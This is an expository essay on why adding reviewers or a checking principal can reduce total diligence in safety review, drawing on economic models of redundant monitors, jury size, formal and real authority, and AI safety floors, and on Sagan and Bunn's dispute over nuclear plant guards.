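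When several people review the same work, the exact result depends on how much effort a thorough review takes. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) derives this in a short model meant to support Scott Sagan's argument that more guards can mean less security. In the model, *n* people independently monitor a system for errors. If an error gets past all of them, the system crashes and each suffers the same penalty.

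Each monitor chooses a miss probability *m*, and a lower *m* takes more effort. Write *w*(*m*) for the cost of that effort, and *L* for the penalty multiplied by the probability that there is an error in the first place. *L* is what each monitor can expect to lose if nobody looks. A monitor whose *n* − 1 colleagues all have miss probability *m*, and who chooses *mᵢ*, faces a total expected burden of

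*L* × *m*^(*n* − 1) × *mᵢ* + *w*(*mᵢ*).

To minimise this, set the slope with respect to *mᵢ* to zero. In the symmetric equilibrium, *mᵢ* equals *m*, so

*L* × *m*^(*n* − 1) = −*w*′(*m*).

The left side is what a monitor gains from being slightly more careful, and the right side is the burden of that extra care. When *n* goes up, the left side shrinks because more colleagues might catch the error. Each monitor responds by becoming less careful, and *m* rises. Cheng proved that this always happens in the model.

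Whether the team as a whole gets worse is a separate matter, since there are now more monitors, each of whom misses more. Multiplying both sides by *m* and dividing by *L* gives the escape probability:

*m*^*n* = −*m* × *w*′(*m*) / *L*.

The number of monitors now appears on the right only through its effect on *m*. So the escape probability falls as the team grows if −*m* × *w*′(*m*) falls as *m* rises. Differentiating shows that this requires

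*m* × *w*″(*m*) / (−*w*′(*m*)) > 1.

The expression on the left is an elasticity, the percentage by which the marginal cost of care drops when the miss probability rises by 1%. Cheng shows that adding monitors makes a crash less likely only if this elasticity is greater than one.

In plainer terms, the elasticity is above one when each further halving of the miss probability takes more effort than the one before. Reviewers who are joined by a colleague can then save a lot of effort by giving up only the last, most laborious bit of care, so they slacken only a little. If later halvings take less effort than earlier ones, reviewers have no such reason to stop there, and they slacken a lot.

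The next table illustrates this with three cost functions, where *a* sets the scale of the cost and *L* equals 4*a*. The stakes are deliberately low, which makes the escape probabilities large. The relevant comparison is down each column.

| Reviewers | *w* = −*a* ln *m* | *w* = *a*(1/*m* − 1) | *w* = *a*(1 − *m*)²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 33.0% | 6.25% |
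| 10 | 25% | 28.4% | 4.8% |

In the first column, every halving takes the same effort and the elasticity is exactly one, so slackening cancels the benefit of additional reviewers, whatever the size of the team. This is Varian's sum of efforts, with effort measured as −ln *m*. In this case, five reviewers read for a total of 83 hours and let through 2.2% of errors, as one reviewer would.

Each halving in the second column takes twice as much effort as the one before, and the elasticity is two. Adding reviewers helps, but much less than the multiplication rule implies. When there are two reviewers, each misses 63% of errors. Ten reviewers who were equally careful would together let through only 1%, but because they relax, they let through 28%.

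With the cost function in the third column, a reviewer can catch every error with a finite effort of *a*/2, and a lone reviewer does. (Cheng assumed that catching every error takes infinite effort, so this function falls outside the model at that point, but the equations hold for two or more reviewers.) In a pair, each reviewer misses 20% of errors; in a team of four, 50%; and in a team of ten, 74%. The elasticity is *m*/(1 − *m*), which passes one when *m* reaches 50%. Each added reviewer therefore makes the work less safe up to the fourth and safer after that, but a team needs 15 members to do better than a pair, and no team does as well as one reviewer alone.

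Very large teams eventually do well in the third column because a first glance takes almost no effort. As *n* grows, *m* approaches one, and by the formula above the escape probability approaches −*w*′(1)/*L*, the marginal cost of the first bit of attention divided by the stakes. This limit is 25% in the first two columns and zero in the third. *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2007) reports that Martinelli (2006) reached a similar conclusion for voters. If the first bit of information has zero marginal cost, a huge electorate can get almost every decision right with each voter making only a tiny effort. This is unlikely to help with a technical safety assessment, where a newcomer may need days to understand the document before noticing anything.

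Cheng also assumed that everyone suffers the full penalty however many monitors there are. In a real organisation, five people who miss the same error may each get only a fifth of the blame. If catching the error in the safety assessment were worth 200 hours instead of 1,000 to each of five reviewers, their total reading would fall from 83 hours to 48 and the escape probability would rise from 2.2% to almost 11%. When blame is divided like this, a new reviewer makes the work less safe even with the cost function in the first column.

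### Easy errors and hard ones

Cheng did not measure real monitors' costs, so a principal can't use the model to tell which column to expect. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) offers a way to guess. In its model, voters put effort into finding out a fact, and those who succeed share it with everyone they are connected to. Better-connected voters have more people to learn from, but they and their contacts search less. Ginzburg found that better-connected voters end up better informed about facts that are easy to establish and worse informed about difficult ones.

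Whether a fact is easy or difficult to find depends on how the chance of success changes during the search. For someone who has searched for a while without success, the relevant ratio is the chance that a little more effort will succeed, divided by the amount of that extra effort. For an easy fact, this ratio falls over time, because most people who will find the fact find it early. For a difficult fact, it rises, because the early effort goes into learning enough to recognise the answer. A few lines of algebra show that the ratio falls exactly when Cheng's elasticity is above one.

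An arithmetic slip or a mislabelled chart in a safety assessment is probably easy to find. Any attentive reader might spot it in the first hour, so more readers are likely to help. A flaw in the design of a test may be visible only to someone who has spent a week reconstructing how the test worked. If eight people each read for ten hours, all of them may stop before that point, whereas one person reading for 80 hours would get past it. Extra layers of review may therefore help least with the errors that organisations most want to catch.

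The volunteer's dilemma is the extreme case of a hard problem, because a check achieves nothing until it is complete and then is certain to succeed. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, larger groups failed less often, contrary to the theory. Ginzburg offers one explanation, which is that players may also need to make an effort to stay focused and avoid mistakes. The chance of success then rises more gradually with effort, and larger groups can be either more or less likely to fail.

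### Committees that vote

Some review boards decide by voting. The traditional argument for making them large is the Condorcet jury theorem. If members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. The theorem would support American judges who have said that six-person juries are inferior to twelve-person ones. But Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, pointed out that the theorem assumes each juror is equally well informed whatever the jury's size. If following a trial takes effort, jurors in a larger jury have less reason to pay attention, and the jury may decide worse.

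Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005) re-examined the model with a numerical example in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and a correct verdict gives every juror a payoff of 1. Being attentive reduces a juror's payoff by 0.1 and leads to the right opinion 75% of the time. The jury follows the majority of its attentive members and tosses a coin if they are tied.

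One attentive juror gets the verdict right 75% of the time. A second adds nothing, because the two either agree or cancel each other out. A third raises the figure to 84.4%, but this gain of 0.094 is slightly less than the effort of attention, which counts as 0.1, so no juror would choose to be the third. The table shows the symmetric equilibrium, in which all jurors are attentive with the same probability. The percentages come from solving Bag and colleagues' equations.

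| Jurors | Correct verdicts if a jury with no attentive members counts as always wrong | Correct verdicts if such a jury tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 78% | 71% |
| 5 | 76% | 70% |
| 12 | 74% | 69% |

Mukhopadhaya made the first assumption, under which three jurors are best. Bag and colleagues consider the coin toss more plausible, and under that assumption every juror added after the first lowers accuracy. Under either assumption, twelve jurors are only four to six percentage points less accurate than a jury of the best size, although each juror is far less attentive.

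Bag and colleagues also showed that the decline depends on all jurors behaving alike. In other equilibria, some jurors ignore the trial completely and the rest behave as a smaller jury would. In a jury of twelve, three might pay attention as often as the members of a three-person jury, while the other nine never do. None of the nine would gain by starting to listen. Under Mukhopadhaya's assumption, such a jury is right 78% of the time however many inattentive members it has, so the extra jurors neither help nor harm.

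There is no obvious reason to rule these equilibria out. Inattentive jurors want whichever number of listeners gives the most accurate verdicts, while attentive jurors want more people to share the listening, so no equilibrium is better for everybody. As in the threshold game, naming the people who should listen would settle which equilibrium the jurors play. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that Meta largely removed a bystander effect in code review by assigning an individual as well as a team.

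Bag and colleagues then subtracted the cost of attention from the value of the verdict, and found that a single juror was best under both assumptions. This is a weak argument for having only one reviewer of safety-critical work, because their calculation counts the value of a correct verdict once, as 1, but adds up every juror's cost of attention. If thousands of people depend on the decision, a small gain in accuracy can be worth much more than the time of a few reviewers.

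Koriyama and Szentes did count the benefit to everyone in society, and they were less worried about large committees. In their model, members choose whether to buy information, then pool it and make the best decision it allows. Up to a certain size, everyone buys information and each additional member makes society better off. The best size is either this limit or one member more. A larger committee can do worse, but not by much. Even in its worst equilibrium, it does better than a committee two members short of the best size.

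How reassuring this is depends on the best committee size. If it is nine, a committee of fifty is sure to do better than a committee of seven. But in the original safety assessment example, private incentives supported only two careful readers. If the best size were two or three, the theorem would guarantee only that a large panel beats a panel of one, or none at all. The theorem also holds only if each additional piece of information is worth less than the one before, with the proportional drop getting smaller each time. Koriyama and Szentes proved that this condition fails when information comes as a simple yes or no, as in Mukhopadhaya's jury.

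Larger panels do much worse if their members never discuss the case. Guha (2016), in *Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, studied juries that vote secretly without deliberating, as Brazilian juries do. A juror who is attentive learns the truth for certain, and one who isn't guesses. Jurors can't use each other's information, but they still care whether their own vote is likely to matter. With the effort of being attentive again set at 0.1, each member of a three-person jury is attentive 77% of the time and the verdict is right 96.5% of the time. With seven jurors, accuracy falls to 85.5%. With 15, each juror is attentive only 8% of the time and accuracy is 62.4%, and in larger juries of identical members, everyone guesses.

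In a different equilibrium, a bare majority of jurors pays attention and outvotes the rest, so the verdict is always right. When paying attention takes this much effort, that equilibrium can exist only in juries of up to five. In a larger jury, an attentive member would do better to stop paying attention and rely on a few lucky guesses.

Guha also found a case in which larger juries can be more accurate. Suppose inattentive jurors are wrong 80% of the time, perhaps because a misleading impression is the easiest one to form. Juries of 7 to 41 then have two symmetric equilibria, one with high attention and one with low. In the low-attention equilibrium, accuracy rises with size, and Guha concludes that larger juries are better where social norms tolerate slacking. But accuracy rises only from 6.5% with seven jurors to 14.2% with 15, and both are far worse than tossing a coin.

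The low-attention equilibrium is also a tipping point, as in the threshold game. It is at 5% attention with seven jurors and 21% with 15, so jurors on a larger jury need more confidence in each other to keep attention from collapsing. With three or five jurors, only the high-attention equilibrium exists. Small panels therefore seem better on Guha's numbers, even where slacking is common.

Changing the voting rule can also alter the incentive to prepare. Koriyama and Szentes describe a result by Persico (2004) that requiring a strong consensus to overturn the status quo is optimal only if members' information is accurate. Otherwise a single vote is too unlikely to change the outcome for members to bother informing themselves. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) cites a related finding by Gerardi and Yariv that the best committee size depends on how hard it is for members to get information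 and how precise that information is, so no single panel size will suit every kind of review.

### When to add a sixth reviewer

In these models, who the head of the organisation with five reviewers adds, and what that person reviews, matter more than the number of reviewers. A sixth reviewer helps if they can find errors with less effort than the others, or if they review a part that nobody has been reading. A sixth reviewer similar to the others also helps if the likely errors are easy to find, because the first five will then reduce their effort only a little.

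Adding a reviewer doesn't change the escape probability if reading is equally productive whoever does it, because the others cut back by as much as the newcomer contributes. It also has no effect if the panel has already settled who reads and the newcomer joins those who don't. The head may still feel safer with one more signature.

A sixth reviewer makes the work less safe if finding the error takes long, concentrated effort that each reviewer would rather leave to someone else. It also does so if blame for a missed error is spread over more people, or if the board votes without discussion and the new reviewer's guess counts as much as a careful judgement. If each reviewer checks a separate part, adding one careless reviewer can lower everyone's standard.

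All of this assumes that the reviewers and the head want the same thing. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, studied a political principal who decides how many agencies should handle a task when the agencies may have their own aims. Using several agencies can help if their aims differ from the principal's. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, and several can then be less effective than one because each leaves the effort to the others. By the same reasoning, a second reviewer is most useful when the head doubts the first one's motives. If the first reviewer already wants to find the error, giving that person more time may be better than adding another reviewer.

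## Why the principal checks less when reviewers check more

So far, the head of the organisation has mostly signed whatever the reviewers sent up. But the head can also read the safety assessment. Better reviewers leave fewer errors for the head to find, so a head with plenty of other work has reason to read less. As a result, better reviewers may make the work only a little safer, and in some cases they make it less safe.

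### How much of the gain survives

Let *x₀* be the head's effort and *X* the reviewers' total effort, and suppose that all these efforts add up. The work is free of serious error with probability *P*(*x₀* + *X*), which is worth *v* to the head, and the head's own effort costs *C*(*x₀*). The head's payoff is

*v* × *P*(*x₀* + *X*) − *C*(*x₀*),

and the head keeps reading until one more hour is worth exactly what it costs:

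*v* × *P*′(*x₀* + *X*) = *C*′(*x₀*).

To find out how the head responds when the reviewers do more, differentiate both sides with respect to *X* and rearrange:

*dx₀*/*dX* = *vP*″ / (*C*″ − *vP*″).

*P*″ is negative because each hour of reading adds less safety than the one before. If each of the head's hours is more burdensome than the last, *C*″ is positive and the fraction lies between −1 and 0. When the reviewers put in one more hour, the head therefore cuts back by less than an hour, so this crowding out cancels only part of the safety gain.

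Suppose, as before, that catching the error is worth 1,000 hours of work to the head, and that every 50 hours of reading, whoever does it, divides the escape probability by ten. The head's first hour of reading displaces an hour of ordinary work. Later hours displace more important work, and by the tenth hour the displaced work is worth twice as much. If the reviewers read for 50 hours in total, the head reads for 14 and 5.2% of errors escape. If the reviewers read for 60 hours, the head reads for only nine and 4.1% escape. If the head had still read for 14 hours, 3.3% would have escaped. Once the reviewers reach 83 hours, the head doesn't read at all, so any further reading by the reviewers is no longer offset by a cut in the head's.

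The total still rises if the head and the reviewers respond to each other at the same time. Each person's effort depends on the total and falls when the total rises. If one reviewer became keener and the total didn't rise, nobody else would have reason to cut back, so the keener reviewer's extra hours would raise the total. The exception is when every hour is equally burdensome to the head, as in Varian's model. *C*″ is then zero, the fraction is −1, and a head who is still reading cuts an hour for every hour the reviewers add.

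Much depends on *C*″ being positive. Measured in units that add up across people, *C*″ is positive only if each further halving of the miss probability takes more effort than the one before. Cheng found the same condition for adding monitors. If later halvings take less effort, a head may cut back by more than the reviewers add, even though the response is smooth.

In a model from *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), two parties each choose the probability *x* that their own protective measure works, at a cost of (*c*/2)*x*². The system is safe if either measure works, and safety is worth *V* to each party. A party's best choice of *x* is *V*/*c* multiplied by the chance that the other measure fails, so it falls as the other measure becomes more reliable. Suppose the head of an organisation is one party, the reviewers are the other, and *V*/*c* is 0.7. Without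 reviewers, the head catches 70% of errors and 30% escape. If the organisation appoints reviewers who catch 30% of errors, the head catches only 49% of the rest, and 36% of all errors escape. The reviewers have to catch 57% of errors before the work is as safe as it was with the head alone.

The same model supports one argument for a head who ignores the reviewers. If both parties choose freely, each catches 41% of errors and 35% escape. If each prepares as though the other will do nothing, each catches 70% and 9% escape. Both are also better off, even after counting their extra effort, as long as *V*/*c* is below about 0.78. Above that, they duplicate so much of each other's work that the added safety is not worth the effort to them, although it may still be worth it to people outside.

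### When reading has a fixed cost

A head who has not followed the tests may need two days to understand the assessment before making a single useful comment. In that case, the head can't simply read for a few hours less and must decide whether to read the assessment at all.

Suppose that reading takes time the head values at 5 units, and that an escaped error is a loss of 100 units. A head who reads catches 80% of the errors the reviewers missed. As in the earlier examples, everyone assumes there is an error to find.

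| Errors the reviewers miss | Worth of the head's reading | Does the head read? | Escape probability | Head's expected loss, including the cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | Yes | 2.0% | 7.0 |
| 7% | 5.6 | Yes | 1.4% | 6.4 |
| 6% | 4.8 | No | 6.0% | 6.0 |
| 3% | 2.4 | No | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| 1.4% | 1.1 | No | 1.4% | 1.4 |

When the reviewers improve slightly, from missing 7% to missing 6%, the head stops reading and the escape probability more than quadruples. The reviewers would have to cut their miss rate to 1.4% to make up for the head not reading.

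The head stops reading when the reviewers' miss rate falls below the cost of reading divided by the product of the head's catch rate and the loss. Here that threshold is 5/(0.8 × 100), or 6.25%. At that point the escape probability rises fivefold, from 1.25% to 6.25%. A more skilful head who caught 95% of the remaining errors would stop at 5.3%, and the escape probability would rise twentyfold. The proportional increase in risk is therefore larger when a more skilful head decides that the reviewers are good enough.

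When the reviewers improve, the head's expected loss falls from 6.4 to 6.0, because the time saved is worth more to the head than the added risk. The head would therefore see no warning in their own accounts. However, the expected loss rises from 1.4 to 6 for a member of the public who would also lose 100 from an escaped error and who saves no time.

The more the head and the reviewers trust the authors, the less incentive they have to read the assessments. If only one assessment in ten contains a serious error, the head stops reading once the reviewers miss fewer than 62.5% of errors, which even a rather poor panel can achieve.

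Reviewers who understood this would have an odd incentive to be less careful. If they also lose 100 when an error escapes, they are better off missing 7% than 6%, because the head will then read and catch most of what they missed. They would also do less work. This incentive exists only if the head can tell how careful they were.

The head usually has to guess how many errors the reviewers miss, and decides whether to read the report based on that guess. If the head skips it believing that the reviewers miss 6% of errors, but they really miss 30% because several signed without looking, then 30% of errors escape. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026) examines hidden slackness in a chain of review. An analyst writes a report, and each later reviewer sees the previous verdict and one new piece of private evidence. The reviewers expect the analyst to have worked hard and weigh the report accordingly.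 If the analyst secretly slackens, the report changes but the reviewers still interpret it the same way, so nobody takes extra care to compensate. Similarly, a head who sees that reviewers are diligent puts in less effort, and would not put in more if those reviewers secretly slackened.

An organisation can therefore become better able to check its work and end up checking it less. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between an AI company's capacity for oversight and the oversight it achieves, since the company may skip checks it could have made because of cost or negligence. They propose tracking how researchers divide their time and assessing how well past oversight worked. A simple version would be to record the head's reading hours before and after a change in the panel.

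### When the principal's checking discourages others

The principal's checking can also reduce reviewers' effort, because people may work less hard if they expect the person in charge to redo or overrule their work. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model both effects in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A head who signs a recommendation without reading it has only formal authority, while the people who wrote it have real authority.

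In the model, a principal and an agent are looking for a good project among several that look alike at first. By making an effort, the principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project that is best for the principal, worth *B*. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes. The agent proposes his own favourite, which is worth *b* to him and on average *αB* to the principal, where *α* measures how closely the agent's choice suits the principal. Similarly, the principal's favourite is worth *βb* to the agent. If neither is informed, there is no project. With effort costs *g_P*(*E*) and *g_A*(*e*), the payoffs are

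principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g_P*(*E*)

agent: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g_A*(*e*).

Setting the slope of each payoff to zero gives the conditions for the best efforts:

(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g_P*′(*E*)

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g_A*′(*e*).

The principal's effort and the agent's effort are substitutes. In the principal's condition, investigating is worth less when the agent works harder or when their interests are closer, so a principal who trusts a hard-working agent mostly approves what he proposes. The agent's condition contains the factor 1 − *E* because his work counts only when the principal has not learned enough to overrule him.

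A principal can therefore gain from being busy. Suppose that *α* is 0.8, the agent's effort costs *be*²/2, and the principal's costs *kBE*²/2, where a larger *k* means a busier principal. With *k* = 1.2, each is informed half the time, and the principal's payoff is 0.55*B*. With *k* = 2, the principal is informed only 17% of the time, but the agent is informed 83% of the time, and the principal's payoff rises to 0.69*B*. Aghion and Tirole show that, in a sense, the best organisations always keep their principals overloaded.

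They also found that an agent may withhold information that would make it easier for the principal to investigate. Under the principal's authority, sharing this information helps the agent only if *β* is greater than *e*. An agent who has worked hard and expects to be overruled does better to withhold it, and the principal then has even less reason to investigate.

Applying this to safety review takes care, because a reviewer looking for errors doesn't normally have a favourite project. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as doing wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling from the firm. In those models, more monitoring makes the agent behave better. So reviewers should work harder if the head spends the time finding out whether they really read the assessment, but they may decide that their own analysis was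 a waste of effort if the head repeats it and replaces their conclusions.

Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, argue that even intervention of the second kind can motivate people. Their example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one, and whose designers often said that his involvement motivated them. In their model, the agent looks for an idea and the principal then investigates whether it is good. Suppose half of all ideas are worth 3 to both of them and the other half are worth -1 to both. If the principal never investigates, an idea is worth 1 to the agent on average. If the principal always investigates and drops the bad ideas, it is worth 1.5, so the agent has more reason to look for ideas and the two efforts are now complements. But if the principal dropped exactly the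 ideas the agent liked, the agent would stop looking.

Careful reading by the head should therefore encourage staff who would themselves suffer from an unsafe release, because their work is then more likely to result in a sound product. It is more likely to discourage them if they expect the head to overrule their warnings to meet a deadline.

Sometimes a principal can also check less without loss, because their own check adds nothing. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) studies a principal who can judge workers directly or through a colleague who is closer to the work. Distance makes it harder to see whether someone made an effort, so the bonus needed to motivate them grows exponentially with distance. If the principal's observations would reveal nothing about the worker beyond what the colleague's already do, the cheapest arrangement is a chain, in which the principal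 monitors the colleague and the colleague monitors the worker. A head who stops rereading the assessment would move towards this arrangement by checking the reviewers instead, but not by dropping both checks.

### Who goes first

Varian also studied what happens when one party acts first and the other sees how much it did. Suppose the head values catching the error at 1,000 hours, the only reviewer values it at 500, and every hour of reading is equally burdensome. Working alone, the head would read for 83 hours and the reviewer for 68. Whoever goes second tops the total up to their own preferred level, or does nothing if the total has already reached it.

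If the reviewer goes first, the reviewer does nothing, because the head will read for 83 hours anyway. Then 2.2% of errors escape. If the head goes first and reads for 83 hours, the head gets a benefit of 895 hours after subtracting the effort. If the head does nothing instead, the reviewer reads for 68 hours, 4.3% of errors escape, and the head gets 957 hours. So the head does nothing, and about twice as many errors escape as when the reviewer goes first.

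The head could not do so little if both had to choose at the same moment, because the party with more at stake would then do all the reading. A head who expected the reviewer to read for 68 hours would want to add 15 more, and the reviewer, expecting that, would cut back. Going first lets the head commit to doing little, provided the head cannot return to the assessment later. A full diary, or a release date soon after the reviewers finish, can have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve the documents they receive if they were not involved earlier.

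Someone with a much larger stake will do the work even when going first. For that to happen in this example, the head would have to value safety about six times as much as the reviewer does.

Varian proved that when reliability depends on the parties' total effort, acting in turn never makes a system more reliable than acting simultaneously, and can make it less so. Reliability is highest when the party with the lower benefit relative to its costs goes first, because the more motivated party then can't leave the work to the other. In layered review the principal normally comes last, which is the safer order if the principal has the most at stake, but only if the principal can see how little the reviewers did. A principal who wrongly believes that the reviewers have put in 83 hours will add none, and nobody will read the work.

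Acting in turn helps more under the weakest-link rule, where parties who choose simultaneously may all put in very little effort. When they act in turn, the first party knows that the next will match its effort, up to the level the less motivated of the two would choose alone. Varian found that this leaves only the best of the simultaneous equilibria.

### A head who supplies the missing check

The last position also matters when the work needs a fixed number of careful checks, as in the threshold game. Published models that combine a threshold, several reviewers and a principal who also checks are hard to find. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2014) comes fairly close, although its principal pays for the work and does none of it. The principal has to motivate a team whose hidden efforts jointly determine whether a task succeeds, such as the routers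 that pass a message across a network when the sender sees only whether it arrived. The principal can gain by having team members make an effort only some of the time, but not when it can observe their efforts.

The threshold game gives some idea of what would change if the principal did some of the checking. In the earlier case of five reviewers, a threshold of three and *c*/*v* = 0.2, suppose the principal goes last, can see who has checked carefully, and adds a check whenever exactly one is missing. The reviewers now need only two careful checks among themselves. In their highest symmetric equilibrium, each checks carefully 55% of the time instead of 76%, and the threshold is met 87% of the time instead of 91%. The principal's willingness to help makes the work slightly less safe, even though the principal adds a check in 28% of cases.

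With the head as a backstop, the reviewers' total effort falls by more than the head's rises, so the average number of careful checks, including the head's, drops from 3.8 to 3.0. But checking becomes less prone to collapse, because the point at which it collapses falls from reviewers expecting each colleague to read less than 24% of the time to less than 6%. A principal who mainly fears that everyone will stop checking might accept a slightly lower success rate to reduce that risk.

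### A safety requirement for the last in line

A law that requires whoever comes last to reach a minimum level of safety can have a similar effect to a backstop. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, studied this with two companies, a provider that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that then adapts it for one purpose, such as summarising doctors' notes.

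The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one company or both. The provider then decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety. The specialist sees the result and can raise performance or safety but cannot lower either. The two companies split the revenue, which depends on the finished product's performance and safety. If either decides that the project isn't worthwhile, neither earns anything.

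The preprint, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), includes a simpler game in which safety is the only quality. Let *β₀* be the level of safety that the provider reaches and *β₁* the final level. If the companies split the revenue equally and the other constants are all one, their profits are

provider: *β₁*/2 − *β₀*²

specialist: *β₁*/2 − (*β₁* − *β₀*)².

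The table gives each company's best choice under different floors, using the preprint's formulas.

| Floor | Provider's investment | Added by the specialist | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
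| Provider 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Provider 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done, so there is no crowding out. If the provider invested nothing, final safety would be only 0.25 and the provider would lose revenue. A floor of 0.40 on the specialist is below the 0.50 the product already reaches, but it guarantees the provider safety of at least 0.40 even if the provider contributes nothing. The provider is then better off investing nothing, because it saves the whole cost of its investment and loses only a little revenue. The specialist does just enough to comply.

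In this example, any legal safety floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the provider would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A floor above 0.50 requires more safety than the market produced, so safety rises, but the provider still leaves nearly all the work to the specialist, whose profit falls to zero.

Floors on both companies are better for safety and for the companies themselves. If the provider voluntarily invested 0.50, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the provider's profit would fall from 0.188 to 0.125. The specialist could promise to add more, but once the provider had invested, the specialist would profit more by breaking that promise. The two floors make the promise enforceable. Safety doubles to 1.00, and each company's profit rises to 0.250.

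Laufer and colleagues proved that if costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation, some weak floor on the specialist always backfires. A weak floor is one no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. A floor on the provider alone never backfires. Under slightly stricter conditions, they also proved that floors a little above the unregulated levels for both companies raise safety and both companies' profits. In 49,686 simulated games, weak floors still backfired when the companies bargained over revenue, under each of three bargaining rules, but only within a narrow range and with modest effects on safety. Floors that benefited both companies covered a wider range.

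These results show what can happen, and Laufer and colleagues state that their numbers do not measure the effect of any real law. The model has one provider and, in the proofs, one specialist. Competition among providers might weaken the effect, since specialists could choose one that had invested more in safety. In the model, the companies also care about safety only because it brings in revenue, and the provider knows exactly how the specialist will respond. A provider that would be liable for a disaster would have less reason to cut its investment.

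The nearest historical case they offer is a loose match. In the 1990s, American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for harmful posts because it moderated what users wrote, while CompuServe, which did not moderate, escaped liability. Congress then passed Section 230, a law shielding such services, partly because it worried that the rulings would discourage moderation. A head who would be blamed for an error if they had read the assessment, but not if they had signed on the reviewers' advice, has a similar reason not to read it.

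In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a minimum standard that applies only to specialists with a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but sets no rules for their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their quality control because they expect the restaurants to catch any problem. Similarly, a company that knows its product must pass a modest outside audit before release might do less checking of its own.

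Laufer also points out that a company making medical software cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the general model. This is a problem for the law and also for the equations, which put both companies' investments on a single scale, so that the specialist can make up for anything the provider leaves out. If only the provider can see some flaws, a product could meet the specialist's floor and still be less safe than the table implies.

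## What is observed among human reviewers

The models do not show how much less effort real people make when someone else is also checking. Reviews of safety assessments are too few and too slow to provide much evidence. Nurses, control-room operators and programmers make the same kind of check thousands of times, so researchers can count what they do and what they miss. But the best-known argument that extra people can make a system less safe is about guards.

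### Guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told Congress that American nuclear facilities needed more guards. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

Sagan gives three reasons why adding guards may make a site less secure. The first is common-mode error, where a single fault disables everything at once. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, each added guard might be working for the attackers. The second reason is shirking, because guards who know that others are on duty may take less care. The third is overcompensation, when an organisation that feels better protected takes risks it would otherwise avoid.

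Only shirking is free-riding, but two other problems can also affect a review panel. A member who circulates a confident but mistaken opinion early can mislead the others, and a company with a large panel may feel safe enough to release something riskier.

To illustrate shirking, Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the benefit of adding guards depends on that assumption. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under Sagan's assumption and under three alternatives Bunn proposed, calculated from the formulas he describes.

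| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each keeps 85% of their effectiveness per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard | Each starts at 10% and improves by a fifth per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

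Under Sagan's assumption, five guards do worse than one and six are useless. If each guard instead keeps 85% of their effectiveness whenever a colleague joins, the force improves until it has five members and then slowly declines. Bunn thought this more plausible than Sagan's version, since many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't believe that guards become useless. That is weak evidence, because organisations can continue an ineffective practice for decades. In the free-rider models, a guard whose five colleagues have all stopped watching has a great deal to gain by watching, which is a better reason to doubt a complete collapse.

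The last column allows for guards who do better in larger numbers. Some guards at American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and that they expected their colleagues to run too. These guards' efforts are strategic complements, so reinforcements might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also post two people wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. But Bunn noted that a plant that expands its force quickly may overwork its existing guards or check recruits less thoroughly. He concluded that Sagan had shown that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, but not that more guards would fail to improve security.

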